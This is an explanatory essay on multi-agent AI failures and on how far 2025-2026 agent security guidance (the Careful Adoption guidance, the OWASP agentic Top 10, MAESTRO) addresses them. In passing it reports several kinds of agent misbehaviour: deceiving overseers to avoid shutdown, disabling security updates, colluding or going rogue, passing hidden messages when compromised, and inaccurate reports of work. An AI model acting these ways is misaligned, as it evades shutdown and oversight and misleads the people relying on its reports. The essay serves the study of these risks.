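# Multi-Agent AI Failures and What Agent Security Guidance Covers

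## What counts as a multi-agent failure and as a security control

A multi-agent failure is a harmful outcome caused by the way several artificial intelligence (AI) agents interact. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions. At present it is usually a language model with a memory and access to software tools. Researchers on multi-agent risk study how agents affect each other, while the security guidance published in 2025 and 2026 is intended mostly for a single organisation that wants to protect its own agents against compromise and error.

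Suppose a supplier has 1,000 units of a machine part, and 300 factories each use an agent to buy from it. Each factory needs three parts this month, 900 in all, so there is enough stock. But every agent has been told never to let its factory run out, and when a port closes, each one orders ten. The first hundred orders empty the warehouse. The other two hundred agents reload the supplier's site repeatedly to look for stock, until the site goes down. Every agent logged in with valid credentials, stayed within its spending limit and did what its owner had asked.

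A factory that examines its own agent will find nothing to correct, and nobody was responsible for watching all three hundred agents at once. The supplier could have capped orders at three per customer, but that control would have worked only if someone there knew or guessed what the factories actually needed.

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, so the example has three hundred principals. A population is the set of all agents whose actions affect one another, whoever owns them. When a population has a single principal, such as a company that puts fifty agents to work on one project, somebody has the authority to change every agent, but nobody has that authority over all the factories' agents.

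### Three ways for agents to fail together

The most detailed classification of these failures comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), written by forty-four researchers at universities, institutes and AI companies. It sorts failures by whether the agents' goals coincide and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. The researchers reserve the word "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, though they admit that the line is not always clear. The distinction hardly matters in the factory case, because three hundred simple reordering scripts would also have emptied the warehouse.

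Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to reach it because their actions are incompatible. For example, drivers who all want to avoid a collision can still crash if some keep to the left and others keep to the right. Hammond and colleagues use "the same goal" strictly, to mean that the agents want the same outcome, as members of a team that wins or loses together do. Two agents competing for a single prize don't share a goal in this sense, because each wants a different winner. People rarely have identical goals, but one principal can easily give the same goal to several AI agents.

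Conflict covers agents whose goals differ but partly overlap. An outcome counts as conflict if it is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one agent could do better without any other doing worse. This includes wars and lawsuits, but also overfishing, or an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The parts shortage fits as well. A hundred factories now hold seven spare parts each, 700 altogether, while the two hundred idle factories need 600. If an idle factory would pay more for three parts than a stocked one gains from keeping them in reserve, a resale would leave both better off, and the outcome is off the frontier until someone makes that trade. The classification leaves out cases where interests are completely opposed, because one agent's gain is then always another's loss and this kind of failure is impossible.

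Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. The standard example is sellers who keep prices high together. The word usually implies secrecy and often a breach of law, but Hammond and colleagues relax both conditions because it is hard to ascribe an intention to a simple pricing algorithm, and existing law may not cover what it does. They also include agents with the same goals that cooperate when they should not, which matters when one AI system is supposed to check another's work.

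Progress in AI may affect the three failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. They warn that more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse, because in those cases the agents' goals are at odds with what everyone else wants.

### Seven risk factors, one of them security

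Beneath the three failure modes the same authors place seven risk factors, by which they mean mechanisms that can bring about a failure largely regardless of what the agents want:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something relevant that another does not, as the seller of a used car knows its condition better than the buyer.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents, or in how they connect, changes the behaviour of the whole group.
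- Selection pressures: training, competition and users' choices favour agents with undesirable habits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents adapt to each other and set off feedback loops or unpredictable swings.
- Commitment and trust: agents forgo joint gains because they cannot rely on each other's promises, or they use binding commitments to make threats.
- Emergent agency: a collection of harmless systems acquires goals or capabilities that none of its members has.
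- Multi-agent security: systems of many agents bring new kinds of attack and new weaknesses.

The factors overlap, and the paper does not present the list as complete. A conflict might begin with an information asymmetry, grow through destabilising dynamics and then continue because neither side can make a credible promise.

Security is one of the seven factors. It includes attacks by swarms of agents, large-scale manipulation of people, and security breaches that spread from agent to agent. Nobody has weighed the factors against each other, so the list doesn't show how much of the risk comes from security. Security measures also appear under network effects, where Hammond and colleagues recommend better protection for the AI systems on which many others depend. Most of the seven factors can operate without an attacker.

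Hammond and colleagues deliberately exclude from their classification every risk that would arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. An agent that misreads an instruction and deletes a customer database is therefore excluded, though a security team might consider it a top priority. They also set aside alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its principal wants. They argue that solving it would not prevent conflict between agents whose principals have diverging interests. The factories example supports this, since each agent there served its principal faithfully.

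The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the classification, acknowledged in its February 2025 announcement, *New Report*, that most of the dynamics it describes had not yet emerged. Hammond and colleagues infer what more capable agents might do from laboratory experiments and older automated systems, such as trading and pricing software. Their categories are a good guide to which failures to look for, but weaker evidence of how often those failures will occur.

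### What a security control protects, and against what

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a standard definition of a security control in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue that US federal agencies must apply to their information systems. A control is a safeguard or countermeasure used to manage information security risk and to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. Controls can be technical (a password check), physical (a locked door) or administrative (a staff training course).

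Confidentiality means that people and programs without authorisation cannot read the information. Integrity means that nobody can improperly alter or destroy it. The glossary defines availability as "timely and reliable access to and use of information".

These three properties cover only one of the two failures in the parts shortage. The crashed website is a loss of availability, which security teams can remedy by limiting how many requests each customer sends per minute. They developed such limits largely to stop deliberate floods of traffic, but the limits work whatever the motive. The empty warehouse leaves the factories without parts, but the supplier's records are accurate, no outsider has read them, and every customer could consult them before the crash. A rule of three parts per customer would have shared out the stock, but it would have protected the fair distribution of goods, which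 is not one of the three properties.

Security controls address errors and structural failures as well as attacks. In its catalogue, NIST lists among the dangers "hostile attacks, human errors, natural disasters, structural failures, foreign intelligence entities, and privacy risks". The word "including" comes before the list, so other dangers may also count. In the abstract of the previous edition, NIST specified that human errors may be intentional or unintentional.

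Some of the controls do not assume an adversary. One asks an organisation to work out how long a component usually runs before it fails and to have a substitute ready by then. Another requires fail-safe procedures for events such as a loss of communication between critical components. The procedure may be to alert an operator, restart the system, shut it down or do nothing. A third covers security mechanisms that an organisation has spread over several parts of a system. NIST warns that these mechanisms can interact in unforeseen ways and cause cascading failures, interference or gaps in coverage. The control asks the organisation to coordinate them by design, for instance by making sure that every part has received a software patch before anyone changes a setting that depends on it.

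That last control comes close to the concerns of Hammond and colleagues, but it requires a designer with authority over all the interacting parts, and the factories' agents have three hundred owners and no common designer.

Security specialists use a threat model to help decide which controls to apply. It describes what could harm a system, by which route, and what would be lost. NIST similarly tells organisations to consider their specific vulnerabilities, how likely a threat is to exploit them, and how much damage would follow. A factory's threat model for its purchasing agent might list stolen credentials, a forged invoice, a web page with hidden instructions that the agent obeys, and a misread quantity. The definition would also allow the factory to list 299 other agents that are working properly, but that entry describes no vulnerability in the factory's own system and nobody who exploits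 one. The factory would have few countermeasures to list for it. It could order earlier or order more, but either would make the rush worse.

The reason is the system boundary, the physical or logical perimeter of a system. US federal systems have a formal version called the authorisation boundary, which includes all the components that one senior official approves for operation and excludes connected systems that are approved separately. Someone is responsible for the risk inside the boundary and can order changes there. With systems outside it, an organisation can filter what comes in, restrict what goes out, or refuse to connect.

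NIST's controls are also meant to protect other organisations and the nation, and the approving official must explicitly accept the risk to them too. The catalogue also provides for common controls, such as a shared login service, which one body runs and many systems inherit. A common control can reach many agents at once, and NIST points out that it can become a single point of failure for all of them. But a shared login service checks each agent as it arrives and does not add up what the agents are ordering.

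A population-level control measures or limits what many agents do together. A safeguard that added up the orders or limited their total would be one. A security control can also be a population-level control. The supplier's limit on requests per customer is a borderline case, because it restricts each agent separately to protect a site they all share.

### Emergent failure and its neighbours

The parts shortage is an emergent failure, meaning a harmful outcome of interaction that nobody can trace to a fault, a compromise or a breach of permission in any single agent. Hammond and colleagues credit Mogul in 2006 and Altmann and colleagues in 2024 with earlier work on emergent failures in multi-agent systems. They use "emergent agency" more narrowly, to mean new goals or capabilities at the level of the group, and the factories' agents developed neither. The shortage better fits their remark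 that an AI system may function as intended locally while it contributes to significant harm globally.

Since other kinds of trouble can look the same from outside, it helps to have a question for telling each of them apart.

An agent is compromised if anyone other than its principal gained control over what it did, whether through stolen credentials, altered code, or text that the agent read and took for an instruction. A case involving a compromised agent is an attack, however many agents joined in. Cases are harder to classify when an outsider steers the whole population without breaking into any part of it. If a speculator had invented the port closure, for example, every agent would have responded sensibly to a lie. That too is better classed as an attack, although inspecting any one agent would reveal no tampering.

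An agent is faulty when its principal would call its action a mistake even if no other agent existed. An agent that orders 1,000 parts because it misplaced a digit is faulty, and so is one that exceeds its spending limit on its own account. An agent that orders ten parts when a port has just closed is not faulty.

It makes more sense to judge each agent by its principal's instructions and the information it had than by whether it foresaw the rush. If all three hundred agents were faulty for not foreseeing it, no failure would count as emergent, because one can always blame each participant for not anticipating the rest. Besides, an agent that foresaw the rush and served only its own factory would have ordered faster.

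The test for a cascade that starts from one fault is whether repairing a single defect would have prevented the whole harm. Suppose one agent misreads the supplier's page and reports that the part is going out of production, and two hundred others pass the report on and rush to buy. The damage is as wide as in the original case, but an investigator can trace it to the misreading. Testing whether removing an agent would have prevented the harm can give the wrong answer. It works for the factories, because if any one is removed, the others still order 2,990 parts. But if two pricing agents undercut each other until both their owners lose money, removing either one ends the price war, though neither is defective.

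Correlated error, in which several agents make the same mistake because they share a model, data or inputs, is hard to classify. Each agent is at fault, so by the strict definition the failure is not emergent. But an error rate that a principal would accept in one agent can be ruinous when hundreds of agents err at the same time. If there is a single defect, it may be in the underlying model, which none of the principals built and few could repair. Cascades are similarly hard to classify because they start in one place, but their size depends on how the agents are connected, which fixing the first agent does not change.

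A factory can answer the first two questions for its own agent from its own records. An investigator needs the records of everyone involved to answer the third. In a population with three hundred principals, each factory holds only its own records.

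## What agent security guidance of 2025 and 2026 covers

Most security guidance for AI agents addresses a reader in the position of one of those factories. It is written with the knowledge that agents interact, and some of it explicitly warns about those interactions. A warning helps with a problem like the parts shortage only if it leads to a step the reader can take.

Each document can therefore be judged on whether it describes the interaction failure, whether it offers a control for it, and whether its intended readers could apply that control to agents that belong to somebody else. Describing the failure is the easiest of the three. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) count at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk and argue that almost all of them list risks without showing how an auditor could test for them. The three work for a firm that carries out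 such audits, so they have an interest in making this argument, but it applies well to multi-agent failures.

### The Careful Adoption guidance and its five kinds of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. NCSC New Zealand, also one of the six, lists the publication date as 1 May 2026 on its page for the guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). The agencies wrote it for government, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, with different chapters for the developers, vendors and operators of agents.

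Their general advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. Before automating a repetitive process, organisations should consider whether they could simplify it or drop it. Each factory in the parts shortage could have followed this advice, since an order for ten machine parts is a low-risk task for the factory that places it.

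The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with a scenario. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. In the scenario for this category, a procurement agent can reach financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

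Design and configuration risks come from the way an organisation sets up a system. For example, a system might check an agent's permissions once, at start-up, and reuse the answer for every later request. Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something nobody intended. An agent whose goal is to maximise uptime may switch off security updates because they require a reboot. The agencies also count deception as a behaviour risk, such as when an agent misrepresents its actions to avoid a shutdown.

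Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world, which can spread one error across a whole system. Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a payment or a change to a record, and nobody can work out which decision caused a mistake.

An attacker or a malicious insider drives three of the five scenarios. The structural scenario begins with a small flaw in the way agents hand tasks to each other, and the accountability scenario needs no attacker. The agencies therefore treat security as more than keeping intruders out. But all five scenarios take place inside a single organisation or a single agentic system, so none involves agents whose principals have different interests.

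### What the agencies write about interaction

The Careful Adoption guidance addresses emergent behaviour in multi-agent systems. In the passage on unpredictable behaviour, the agencies write that in multi-agent environments "interactions between agents can evolve in ways that lead to instability ...". This is the sentence closest to the research on multi-agent risk. They add that agents may combine tools or actions in unexpected sequences, which can turn minor errors into major problems. Under structural risks, they warn that because people have a limited understanding of multi-agent dynamics, a system may have nothing to compensate for them, and that amplified bias and other cascading effects may follow. Their conclusion mentions emergent behaviour again.

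The warning is very general, though. A price war, a rush on stock and a deadlock between two agents would all count as instability, and each needs a different remedy. The agencies give no example of such instability and don't pair the warning with a specific control. They are far more specific about compromised agents, listing seven possible routes of attack, from stolen credentials to supply chain tampering.

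The guidance also treats coordination between agents mainly as the work of an attacker. A compromised agent may communicate through hidden channels, pass malicious plans to its peers and exploit the mechanisms by which agents reach consensus. This covers some collusion, but not the case where two uncompromised pricing agents settle on a high price because it profits both owners.

### The main controls and how far they reach

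Much of the agencies' practical advice concerns identity. Every agent should have its own cryptographic keys. An organisation should keep a registry of trusted agents, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent not in the registry. Agents should prove their identity before every privileged action, and prove that they are running unmodified code.

These measures are useful against impostors, but all three hundred purchasing agents would have passed them, because each was what it claimed to be. A registry could still have helped a little, since a supplier that knew it was serving agents from three hundred factories could have estimated how fast a rush would empty the warehouse.

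Least privilege means that an agent has only the access its task requires, for only as long as it needs it. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job ends and permissions that the system checks again at each request. If every factory had limited its agent to three parts, the stock would have been enough. But a limit of ten is reasonable for an agent whose job is to keep production running. Least privilege bases each agent's permissions on its own task, so every agent can stay within its limit while their combined orders exceed the supplier's stock.

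Isolation limits the damage when an agent fails. The agencies advise organisations to divide their agents into separate segments, put high-risk agents in their own domains, and deny agents write access to logs. Isolation directly controls interaction by removing some of the connections through which agents affect each other. It is most effective against the spread of bad messages and corrupted data. The factories' agents exchanged neither, but affected each other through the supplier's stock. Isolation could not remove that connection without stopping the agents from doing their jobs.

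Monitoring comes closest to a control on the whole group of agents. The agencies recommend unified logs of all interactions between agents, and alerts when behaviour departs from a baseline. They also recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against the system's own logs. A company with fifty agents could use these records to notice that all fifty were retrying the same task, even if the retries might look harmless in any one agent's log.

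The agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that agents' logs are often long, repetitive and loosely structured. When agents interact without communicating, a log of their messages will be empty, so a company would have to record what its agents consume as well as what they tell each other.

A human should approve actions that could do a lot of damage or are hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A human reviewer would probably stop an order for 1,000 parts, but an order for ten on the day a port closes looks prudent, and reviewers at three hundred factories would probably each have approved one.

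Some of the agencies' less prominent recommendations apply more directly to groups of agents. They recommend that evaluators test how the presence of other agents affects performance. They also recommend simulations such as multi-agent red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, or chaos testing, in which testers deliberately introduce faults. These simulations address the agencies' own warning most directly, and a company that ran them on its own agents might well discover an instability before it did any harm. Rate limits can interrupt agents that use too many resources, and the agencies suggest that several agents agree before one of them takes a higher-stakes action.

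Nearly all of these controls require authority over the agent, so an organisation can apply them only to agents that it builds, sells or operates. Vendors can do more than their customers. If the factories had all bought the same purchasing agent, its vendor could have built an order limit into every copy. The agencies address vendors but do not ask them to consider what their customers' agents do in combination.

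A few measures extend beyond a single organisation. The agencies want companies and governments to share threat intelligence, agree on common taxonomies and exchange evaluation results. Organisations would then learn of weaknesses and attacks, but a factory would still not know what the other 299 were about to order. In an appendix, the agencies also tell organisations to use only components whose risks the owner understands and accepts, including "possible external effects". The agencies acknowledge here that harm can fall outside the organisation, but they leave the owner to judge the risk.

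### Established frameworks and the limits of component-level analysis

The agencies tell organisations to address AI security "within established cyber security frameworks" and not to treat it as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems are IT systems and face many of the usual threats, so the usual principles of identity management, layered defence and incident response still apply. Later in the same document, they write that risks in agentic systems often emerge from interactions between components, and that "traditional component-level analysis is insufficient".

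Much established practice secures components one at a time, but this is compatible with examining how they interact. An organisation can use a framework to settle who is responsible and which safeguards are available, then use a different kind of analysis to decide where the safeguards should go. For that analysis, the agencies recommend STPA, a method that looks for hazards in how the parts of a system control each other. Established frameworks also address more than single components: NIST's catalogue already has a control for coordinating security mechanisms that an organisation has spread across a system.

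The order of the document makes its advice harder to follow. The instruction to use established frameworks is near the front and applies to every organisation. The recommendation to analyse the whole system is for security practitioners and researchers, and comes in a chapter on future risks, after the chapters on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. A team that worked through the guidance in order would choose its controls before reading that the traditional way of choosing them is inadequate.

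As the agencies describe it, even the wider analysis covers only the architecture of one agentic system. An analyst could extend the analysis to suppliers and competitors, but would need information from them and would have no authority to change what they do.

The agencies also advise organisations to assume, until standards and evaluation methods mature, that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. This advice does not depend on anyone predicting the failure. For example, a company whose agents can cancel an order within a day has some protection against a rush, whatever started it.

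The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued the more recent Canadian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), on 21 July and modified it on 10 September. Its introduction recommends adopting agentic AI "cautiously", where the Australian edition has "with security in mind". Its definition of an agentic system requires a large language model, while the Australian one allows for other AI models. This makes little practical difference because both editions concentrate on systems with a language model at their core. Both have the same five risk categories and intended readers.

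### Three entries in the OWASP Top 10

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP says more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners helped develop the list. Three of its ten entries deal with relations between agents: ASI07 (insecure inter-agent communication), ASI08 (cascading failures) and ASI10 (rogue agents).

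ASI07 is the most conventional of these. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises it as a lack of encryption, authentication or semantic validation (checking that a message's content makes sense). Without these protections, an attacker can alter messages, replay old ones or redirect an agent towards a different goal. The remedy extends beyond one organisation only in that both sides of a conversation have to take part in authentication. It doesn't prevent collusion, because two sellers can still use authentic messages to fix a price.

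ASI08 is more relevant to emergent failure. Adversa AI's *Cascading failures in agentic AI* quotes OWASP as saying that the entry concerns "the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin". SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents*, produced in partnership with OWASP, lists the symptoms, which include rapid spread, spread between customers of a shared service, and feedback loops that repeatedly trigger the same unsafe action.

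OWASP therefore does name feedback loops, but it describes a cascade as amplifying an initial defect, and the parts shortage had none. Its controls may apply more widely than its definition. SecureFlag's *Cascading Failures Vulnerability in LLM* recommends quotas, circuit breakers, checks for gradual changes in behaviour, and tests that replay past activity. A circuit breaker cuts a connection when activity on it passes a set threshold, whether or not there is a defect, so it could also halt a runaway exchange between two agents that are both working properly.

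ASI10 covers agents that depart from what their principals want. SC Media reports OWASP's warning that such agents may be deceptive even when their individual actions look legitimate, and Palo Alto Networks includes agents that collude. This resembles the factory problem, where inspecting any single agent would also have revealed nothing wrong. But agents can collude without going rogue. Two pricing agents that keep prices high at customers' expense may be doing exactly what their owners hoped for.

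For rogue and compromised agents, OWASP's remedies include sandboxes, cryptographic proof of identity and "kill switches" that can cut off a tool or an agent across many deployments. A platform that hosts agents for hundreds of customers could use such a switch on many agents besides its own. But someone would first have to decide which agent to cut off, and in the parts shortage there was no obvious candidate.

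Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write in the launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, that they designed the entries to respond to actual incidents. They name an incident for six of the ten. ASI07 and ASI08 have none, and the example for ASI10 is the "Replit meltdown", which involved a single coding agent. A list based on incidents will naturally offer less guidance on failures that have rarely happened. Focusing on past incidents is defensible for security teams with limited time, especially since the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in 2025 that most of the dynamics in its own classification had yet to emerge.

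### The OWASP guide for systems of many agents

The separate *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0*, dated 23 April 2025, had already applied OWASP's list of agent threats to systems in which several autonomous agents coordinate to achieve "shared or distributed goals". That description fits a team of agents working for one principal better than it fits a market.

*MAESTRO*, a playbook that draws on the guide, shows more clearly how a team might use it. The team divides a system into layers, looks for threats in each, and then looks for threats that arise across layers. The playbook's list of known limitations of multi-agent systems includes coordination failures such as race conditions, in which the result depends on which agent acts first, and deadlocks, in which each agent waits for another. Both are miscoordination when the agents share a goal.

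The playbook treats these failures as security vulnerabilities because an adversary who can influence the timing could exploit them. Two agents that wait for each other forever cause the same delay whether or not somebody provoked it, and the fix may well be the same. A threat model that assumes an attacker can therefore still lead a team to fix failures that happen without one. But it may leave out coordination failures that offer an attacker no advantage.

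In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) credit the guide with covering many attack vectors but find gaps, including unsafe escalation as agents delegate tasks and "emergent covert coordination", or hidden cooperation that develops among agents without anyone having planned it. They work in multi-agent security, where researchers try to identify vulnerabilities from what is mathematically or physically possible, and not only from past incidents.

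Their paper appeared in August 2025, four months before the Top 10. If Palo Alto Networks' summary of ASI10 is accurate, OWASP has since filled part of that gap by including collusion, although under rogue agents.

The table sets out how each document answers the three questions.

| Document | Interaction failure described | Control offered | Use beyond the reader's own systems |
|---|---|---|---|
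| Careful Adoption guidance | Instability in general terms; cascades and compromised agents in detail | Isolation, shared logs, rate limits and multi-agent tests; none specific to conflict between principals | Mainly shared intelligence and evaluation results; vendors can change the agents they sell |
| OWASP Top 10, ASI07 | Forged, altered or replayed messages | Encryption, authentication and checks on content | Yes, if the other party uses the same protections |
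| OWASP Top 10, ASI08 | Cascades from an initial fault, including feedback loops | Quotas, circuit breakers, behaviour checks and replay tests | Partly, for a provider of a service that many customers share |
| OWASP Top 10, ASI10 | Deceptive or colluding agents that have gone rogue | Proof of identity, sandboxes and kill switches | Partly, for a platform that can disconnect customers' agents |
| OWASP multi-agent guide, as applied in *MAESTRO* | Race conditions, deadlocks and inconsistent data | A method for finding threats and planning mitigations | No, except where the team controls the connection |

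The clearest gap in these documents is conflict between agents that faithfully serve principals with competing interests. None of the documents provides a control for it. Each offers some protection against failures within one organisation's system, and several of the controls would also help when no attacker is involved.

### How Nguyen and colleagues scored sixteen frameworks

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) attempted a broader, quantitative comparison of sixteen frameworks, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, and the work of OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the group behind the Top 10. They wrote the paper in response to a request for information from NIST and published it in March 2026, two months before the Careful Adoption guidance came out, so they could not include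 that guidance.

They first assembled an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems. They then prompted a generative AI model to go through it piece by piece and look for threats as an attacker would. The model had to explain how each threat differed from the known risks of a single AI system. Hammond and colleagues restricted their classification in a similar way.

The model produced about 1,700 candidate threats. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI first reviewed them, and the researchers then revised or removed those that were redundant, inaccurate or out of scope. They organised the results into 193 main threats in nine categories and scored each framework against each threat on a scale of 1 to 3, for a total of 3,088 scores.

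One threat on the list adds to the official guidance on human approval. In a workflow with five agents, a person may have to approve five separate requests for a single operation. The volume leads people to approve requests without looking, and an attacker can time a dangerous request for a busy period. Organisations that follow the guidance would do well to consider that adding agents to a workflow can weaken this safeguard, even if nobody changes the approval process.

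OWASP's initiative had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. Across all sixteen frameworks, the weakest category was non-determinism, with a mean score of 1.231. A non-deterministic agent may respond differently to the same input, so passing a test once does not guarantee that it will behave the same way again. Data leakage was the next weakest, at 1.340. Nguyen and colleagues give 2 as the lowest average one should expect. If every score was a whole number, between 77% and 88% of the scores for non-determinism were the lowest possible.

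According to the abstract, no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category. This conflicts with OWASP's 65.3% if that figure is the share of threats covered. OWASP would then cover 126 of the 193 threats, but covering no more than half of each category would limit it to 96.

They could both be true if the percentage is an average score divided by the maximum of 3. An average of 1.96, just short of the expected minimum of 2, gives 65.3%. "Majority coverage" might then mean an average of at least 2 within a category. This would require OWASP to average just below 2 in nearly every category, so it remains a guess about the method.

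The guess affects what the headline figure means. On a scale that starts at 1, a framework with the lowest score on every threat would still get 33.3%. Moving the bottom of the scale to zero would lower OWASP's score from 65.3% to 48%. OWASP would still lead the other frameworks, but it would no longer appear to deal with almost two thirds of the problem.

An AI model proposed the threats on the list, and one certified professional reviewed them in the first round, so the list may reflect the blind spots of both. A different team could reasonably arrive at different threats and a different ranking. The researchers also say that the last phase of their work, a literature search for each threat, is still under way.

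The choice of categories matters more for studying emergent failure. The nine categories cover the tools that agents control, data leaks, malicious instructions planted in an agent's inputs, identity and provenance, corrupted memory, non-determinism, abuse of trust, timing and monitoring problems, and workflow design. None is specifically about conflict, collusion or feedback, although individual threats may touch on these.

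The researchers gave the model a technical description that did cover emergent behaviour in swarms and Nash equilibria among competing agents. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, so agents can be stuck there even when all of them would prefer a different outcome. But the prompts asked for security threats from an adversary's point of view, and a group of agents in a bad equilibrium has no adversary. A framework could therefore score highly on this list and still have no remedy for the factories.

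## Miscoordination and conflict among authorised agents

Agents miscoordinate when they rank all possible outcomes in the same order but fail to reach the best one. For example, two drivers who both want to avoid a crash can still collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Each is following a rule that would work if both drivers used it.

Inspecting agents one at a time is a poor way to find miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues explain why by comparing teams with two-player zero-sum games. In those games, a designer can look for a strategy that guarantees a certain result against any opponent. Teams have no such strategy, because many solutions may work equally well and an agent that has mastered one can fail with a partner that has mastered another.

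### An experiment with two driving conventions

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with models that are now long out of date. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples and people reviewed them. In each simulation, a vision model described the scene to both copies, and each copy chose an action. Untuned models failed in 2 of 40 runs. The fine-tuned models failed in 31 of 40, usually because they left no clear path for the emergency vehicle.

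The experiment had only forty runs, and the researchers deliberately made the models incompatible. It is still a useful illustration because the pair failed as a result of the training that suited each model to its own country. Either model might never have failed among drivers trained the same way. Newer models could communicate which way they are going, but they might not have time in the few seconds before an ambulance arrives.

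### Newer measurements of agents with a shared goal

Most real teams of agents have time to communicate, and they still fail often. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 annotated traces, or step-by-step records of runs, from seven popular frameworks for building teams of language models. They observed that such teams often do barely better than simpler systems on popular benchmarks. From a close analysis of 150 traces, they built a taxonomy of fourteen kinds of failure in three groups. One agent can ruin a run on its own by ignoring its instructions, so the collection cannot show how much of the failure comes from interaction between agents.

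Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated miscoordination in *The Collaboration Tax*. They used 32 puzzles, such as finding a path through a grid, that a single model can usually solve when it has all the information. They then gave two copies of the model half the information each and let them exchange messages. The "tax" is the single model's score minus the pair's score. Because both copies have the same goal and the model can usually solve the puzzles alone, this difference is a fairly clean measure of miscoordination.

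Across eleven models, the weakest lost about half of their success when working in pairs, and more capable models lost less. Agents typically failed by asserting facts that neither half of the puzzle contained, not asking their partner for missing facts, answering without combining the two halves, or accepting the partner's answer without recomputing it. When the researchers added an instruction against each of these habits to the prompt, the pairs recovered about 38% of the loss, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. That is a large gain from four added instructions, but more than half of the loss remained, and the puzzles are much tidier than office work.

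Similar behaviour appeared in tests with more recent models and more realistic tasks. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for separate principals, each with private files and tools. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. In some scenarios the principals' interests coincided, as when several specialists prepared a legal document together.

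Even in the cooperative scenarios, the lead agent often contacted nobody, although it had a directory of its colleagues. Whether it did depended mostly on whether the task description mentioned the documents a colleague held. In an antitrust case, one lead agent reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it, but it had never asked the colleague who had the report. Lead agents also filed their work before their colleagues had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

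No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied on automated tagging for much of the classification and checked as much as they could by hand, so they may have missed some failures. They make claims about which failures occur but not how often, so their results cannot show whether the newest models have a smaller collaboration tax than the ones Sun and colleagues tested.

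### What authentication, validation and logs would have recorded

Authentication would not have detected a problem in any of these cases. Even if the two cars in the driving experiment had signed every message and proved that they were running unmodified code, each would still have pulled over to the wrong side for the other. The antitrust case involved no messages to authenticate.

Validating messages helps a little more, depending on what the check compares. A validator that reads one message at a time will accept "I am moving right" because the message is sensible on its own. A validator that compared both cars' intentions would catch the mismatch, but only if someone had already written a rule that the two must agree. False statements are harder to catch. In one of the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues describe, an agent whose browser tool was switched off told the other agents that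 it had no web access, although it could have fetched pages from the command line. The message came from the right sender in the right format, and only a test of the agent's capabilities would have exposed the error.

Logs are the most useful of the three, at least after the event. A log of the antitrust case would show a finished document and no question to the colleague who held the report. An investigator who knew where the report was could work out what went wrong. But an alert probably would not have gone off, because nothing crashed. *MAESTRO*, which presents a suite for evaluating multi-agent systems and is unrelated to the threat-modelling playbook of the same name, reports that failed runs often finish without a hard error signal.

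People who read complete logs don't always agree on what went wrong. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software-engineering backgrounds examined failed runs and marked the point of failure. All three chose the same point in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%. These annotators had the whole record of each run, but when agents belong to different principals, each principal has only its own part. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that an outsider cannot tell a mistaken "not provided" from a deliberate lie without the logs of what each agent did on its own machine.

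### Shared protocols and joint testing

In theory, agents with identical preferences need very little help to coordinate. One can announce what it will do and the others can adapt, since the first has no reason to lie and the others have no reason to deviate. Hammond and colleagues point out that the agents must still recognise when they need to coordinate and agree on what their words mean. A shared protocol can meet both requirements by making the announcement compulsory and defining its terms.

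A protocol that only carries messages between agents is not enough. When Shekkizhar and colleagues replaced the standard agent-to-agent protocol with a direct relay, outcomes did not change systematically. Checks did happen where the procedure forced them, for example when an automatic comparison rejected a result that differed too much from the reference. The researchers therefore recommend adding structured fields to messages for what an agent can do, what it may disclose and where a fact comes from.

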